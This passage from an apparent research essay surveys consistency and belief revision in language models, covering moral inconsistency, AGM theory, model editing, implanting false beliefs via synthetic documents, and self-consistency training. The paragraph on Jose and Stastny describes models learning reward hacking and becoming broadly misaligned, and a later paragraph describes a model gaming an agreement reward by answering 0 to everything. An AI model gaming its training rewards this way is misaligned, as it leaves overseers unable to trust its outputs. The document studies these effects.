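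Checking also takes time away from other things. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, warn against "coherence at all cost". Someone who sees something puzzling usually thinks about it for a while and then moves on, and it would be irrational to do nothing else until they had worked out every consequence. If a program depends on two files using the same date format, a coding agent that is unsure whether they do should check, but it needn't check every pair of files for contradictions before writing any code.

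### Should moral advice be consistent?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that inconsistency can be desirable in itself on moral questions. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each one, a model would sometimes do better to be inconsistent. In their view, consistency is desirable, but a model can depart from it when there is a recognisable moral or contextual reason and the model makes that reason clear. They criticise tests that treat every inconsistency as a defect.

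*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It reports significant moral inconsistency in several leading models, even within a single school of moral thought, and argues that a system without internal coherence can't reliably align with human values.

The two views are closer than they sound if we consider what causes the inconsistency. Suppose a chatbot tells one user to confess a mistake to her employer and advises another to wait. If the second user would lose his visa by confessing, there is a moral reason for the difference, and the chatbot can state it. If the two users described the same situation in different words, there is no such reason. Stenseke and colleagues' condition would permit only the first kind of difference. The first may not be an inconsistency at all, since a principle such as "confess unless the cost is out of proportion" covers both pieces of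 advice.

The case is harder when two good principles conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other. A thoughtful person might decide such a case differently on different days, and we would probably forgive her. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of a moral-judgement model called Delphi, quotes a remark that gives a reason to be less forgiving of a computer: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." Delphi's judgements sometimes changed with the wording of a question. A chatbot that advises millions of people is in some ways more like a benefits office than a friend, and an office that decided identical claims differently would be treating people unfairly, even if each decision was defensible.

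But the comparison with a policy also gives a reason against consistency. A chatbot that always took the same side in a dispute about, say, caring for elderly parents could push a whole society towards one answer to a question that has no agreed answer. It would be better for the chatbot to set out the conflict in the same way for everyone who asks than to pick a side, whether consistently or at random. Amodei's web of truth is also least plausible for questions like this, because conflicting duties to one's parents and one's children can both be real, unlike two dates for a bridge, which can't both be right.

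### Changing one belief

When a system has two beliefs that conflict, it has to revise at least one of them. The best-known theory of how to do this comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It distinguishes revision, in which an agent takes on new information, from contraction, in which it gives up a belief, as *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) explains. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, puts the rules for revision into plain words. They include the following:

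- Afterwards, the agent believes the new claim.
- It believes nothing except its old beliefs, the new one and what follows from them.
- However badly the new claim conflicts with the old beliefs, the agent doesn't end up believing everything, provided that the new claim could be true.
- Two wordings of the same claim lead to the same result.

People often break these rules, which Camargo says shows only that people are sometimes irrational. The rules also don't fully settle which beliefs to give up. Hase and colleagues note that an agent should give up those that explain and inform least, but that no standard for choosing them is generally accepted. AGM covers only full belief, so Hase and colleagues use Bayes' theorem as their standard for credences.

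Hofweber and colleagues doubt that any such norm applies to present language models, even ones fine-tuned for truthfulness. Revising a belief rationally means responding to evidence, and they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive anything. If a developer edits a model's weights, the change comes from outside and isn't the model's response to a reason. They do think the model ought to be coherent afterwards, however the change came about. If they are right, the models that updated their diagnoses badly in Pal and colleagues' experiment weren't being irrational.

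This seems too strict for a chatbot that can search the web. Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from what others tell them as well as from what they see. A news report that France has moved its capital to Lyon is evidence for a person who reads it, and it seems to be evidence for a chatbot that reads it and changes its answer. A change like this could be rational only if outside evidence caused it. *BeliefShift* (2026) calls such a change revision and distinguishes it from drift, which comes from a bias such as the tendency to agree with users.

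### What else has to change

Even with a clear norm, it can be hard to work out what a revision requires. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should believe after a developer edits it to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian or both something else. An edit that puts Seattle's Space Needle in London comes without a source or any context to help the model interpret the claim. An edit that makes the Moon out of cheese leaves unexplained what the Apollo astronauts brought back. Developers also want models to accept their corrections and reject falsehoods from users, and researchers who test editing rarely specify which of these they are testing.

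Hase and colleagues built a simplified world out of facts from Wikidata, an online database, so that their test would have definite answers. Some facts made others more likely, so that where someone studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on sentences about this world and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after any change. Then they edited single facts in the model, such as where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. After that edit, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but in the model it didn't.

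The edits nearly always worked, but when an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. It often didn't even accept the sentence saying that the new fact "is true". Part of the problem was the model itself, because its probabilities for a sentence and its negation were incoherent before any editing. Hase and colleagues allow that a larger model might do better.

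Larger models and better methods have produced better results. Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about that claim. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether the Earth's year is still the same length. After training, the belief about gravity affected the model's answers to quite distant questions, such as how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This is much closer to revising a belief than anything in the earlier experiment. But the descriptions had already answered some of the questions that a rational believer would have to work out for itself.

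Revisions can also have unwanted effects. According to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, training a model on documents about one false fact damaged its ability to tell real things from invented ones, although its scores on standard tests hardly changed. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tried eight methods for making a model forget dangerous biology. All eight also made it worse at related subjects, with less damage to those less closely related. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) also reports that edits to single facts can affect facts far outside their subject, and that many of these side effects are new errors.

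A model may also talk as though it has changed its mind when the change is shallow. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its training scores it. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in other ways, and Jose and Stastny tried to break that link by training a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to speak favourably of reward hacking, but it still became broadly misaligned once it had learned to do it. Describing reward hacking as acceptable in the model's prompts while it was learning to reward hack did prevent this. They found that documents have predictable effects when they add a new association and unpredictable ones when they have to override an old one.

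### When agreement spreads an error

Developers could try to remove contradictions by training a model to answer consistently. One method is to have the model answer the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the model for giving it. This needs no answer key and often improves accuracy at first, because a capable model's most common answer is usually right.

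The method makes a chatbot less accurate when its most common answer is wrong. Suppose a chatbot says that the bridge opened in 1907 in 40% of its answers and in 1894, the true year, in 35%, with other years making up the rest. Each round of training makes 1907 more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward the probability of the most common answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. With enough training, the chatbot would say 1907 almost every time, so its answers would be consistent but wrong.

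A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can also learn to give consistent answers that ignore the question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) points out that the surest way to earn the reward is to give the same answer to everything, and in its experiments accuracy collapsed while the reward for agreement jumped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that had learned to do this. On one problem about preparing a sugar solution and another about the top speed of a wheel, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. In a less extreme case, *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that a model's answers came to agree with each other faster when it was trained this way than when researchers supplied the correct answers, but that the extra agreement didn't make the answers more accurate.

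*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that training on agreement can work about as well as training on verified answers, depending on whether the errors across many questions have something in common. Errors that point in different directions can partly cancel out, but a shared error builds up. Researchers haven't settled when the method works. Krestnikov's small models similarly showed some resistance to random errors but generally none to a consistent false rule. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes safeguards for when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

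If the winning answer is wrong, making a model's other beliefs fit it would spread the error. A chatbot that had settled on 1907 instead of 1894 would get the bridge's age wrong, add it to a list of Edwardian structures and perhaps credit it to an engineer who was too young to have designed it. The user would also lose a useful warning, because someone who gets two different dates knows to look the date up. Developers need evidence from outside the model, such as the town's records or a dated photograph of the opening, to resolve the contradiction in favour of the right date.
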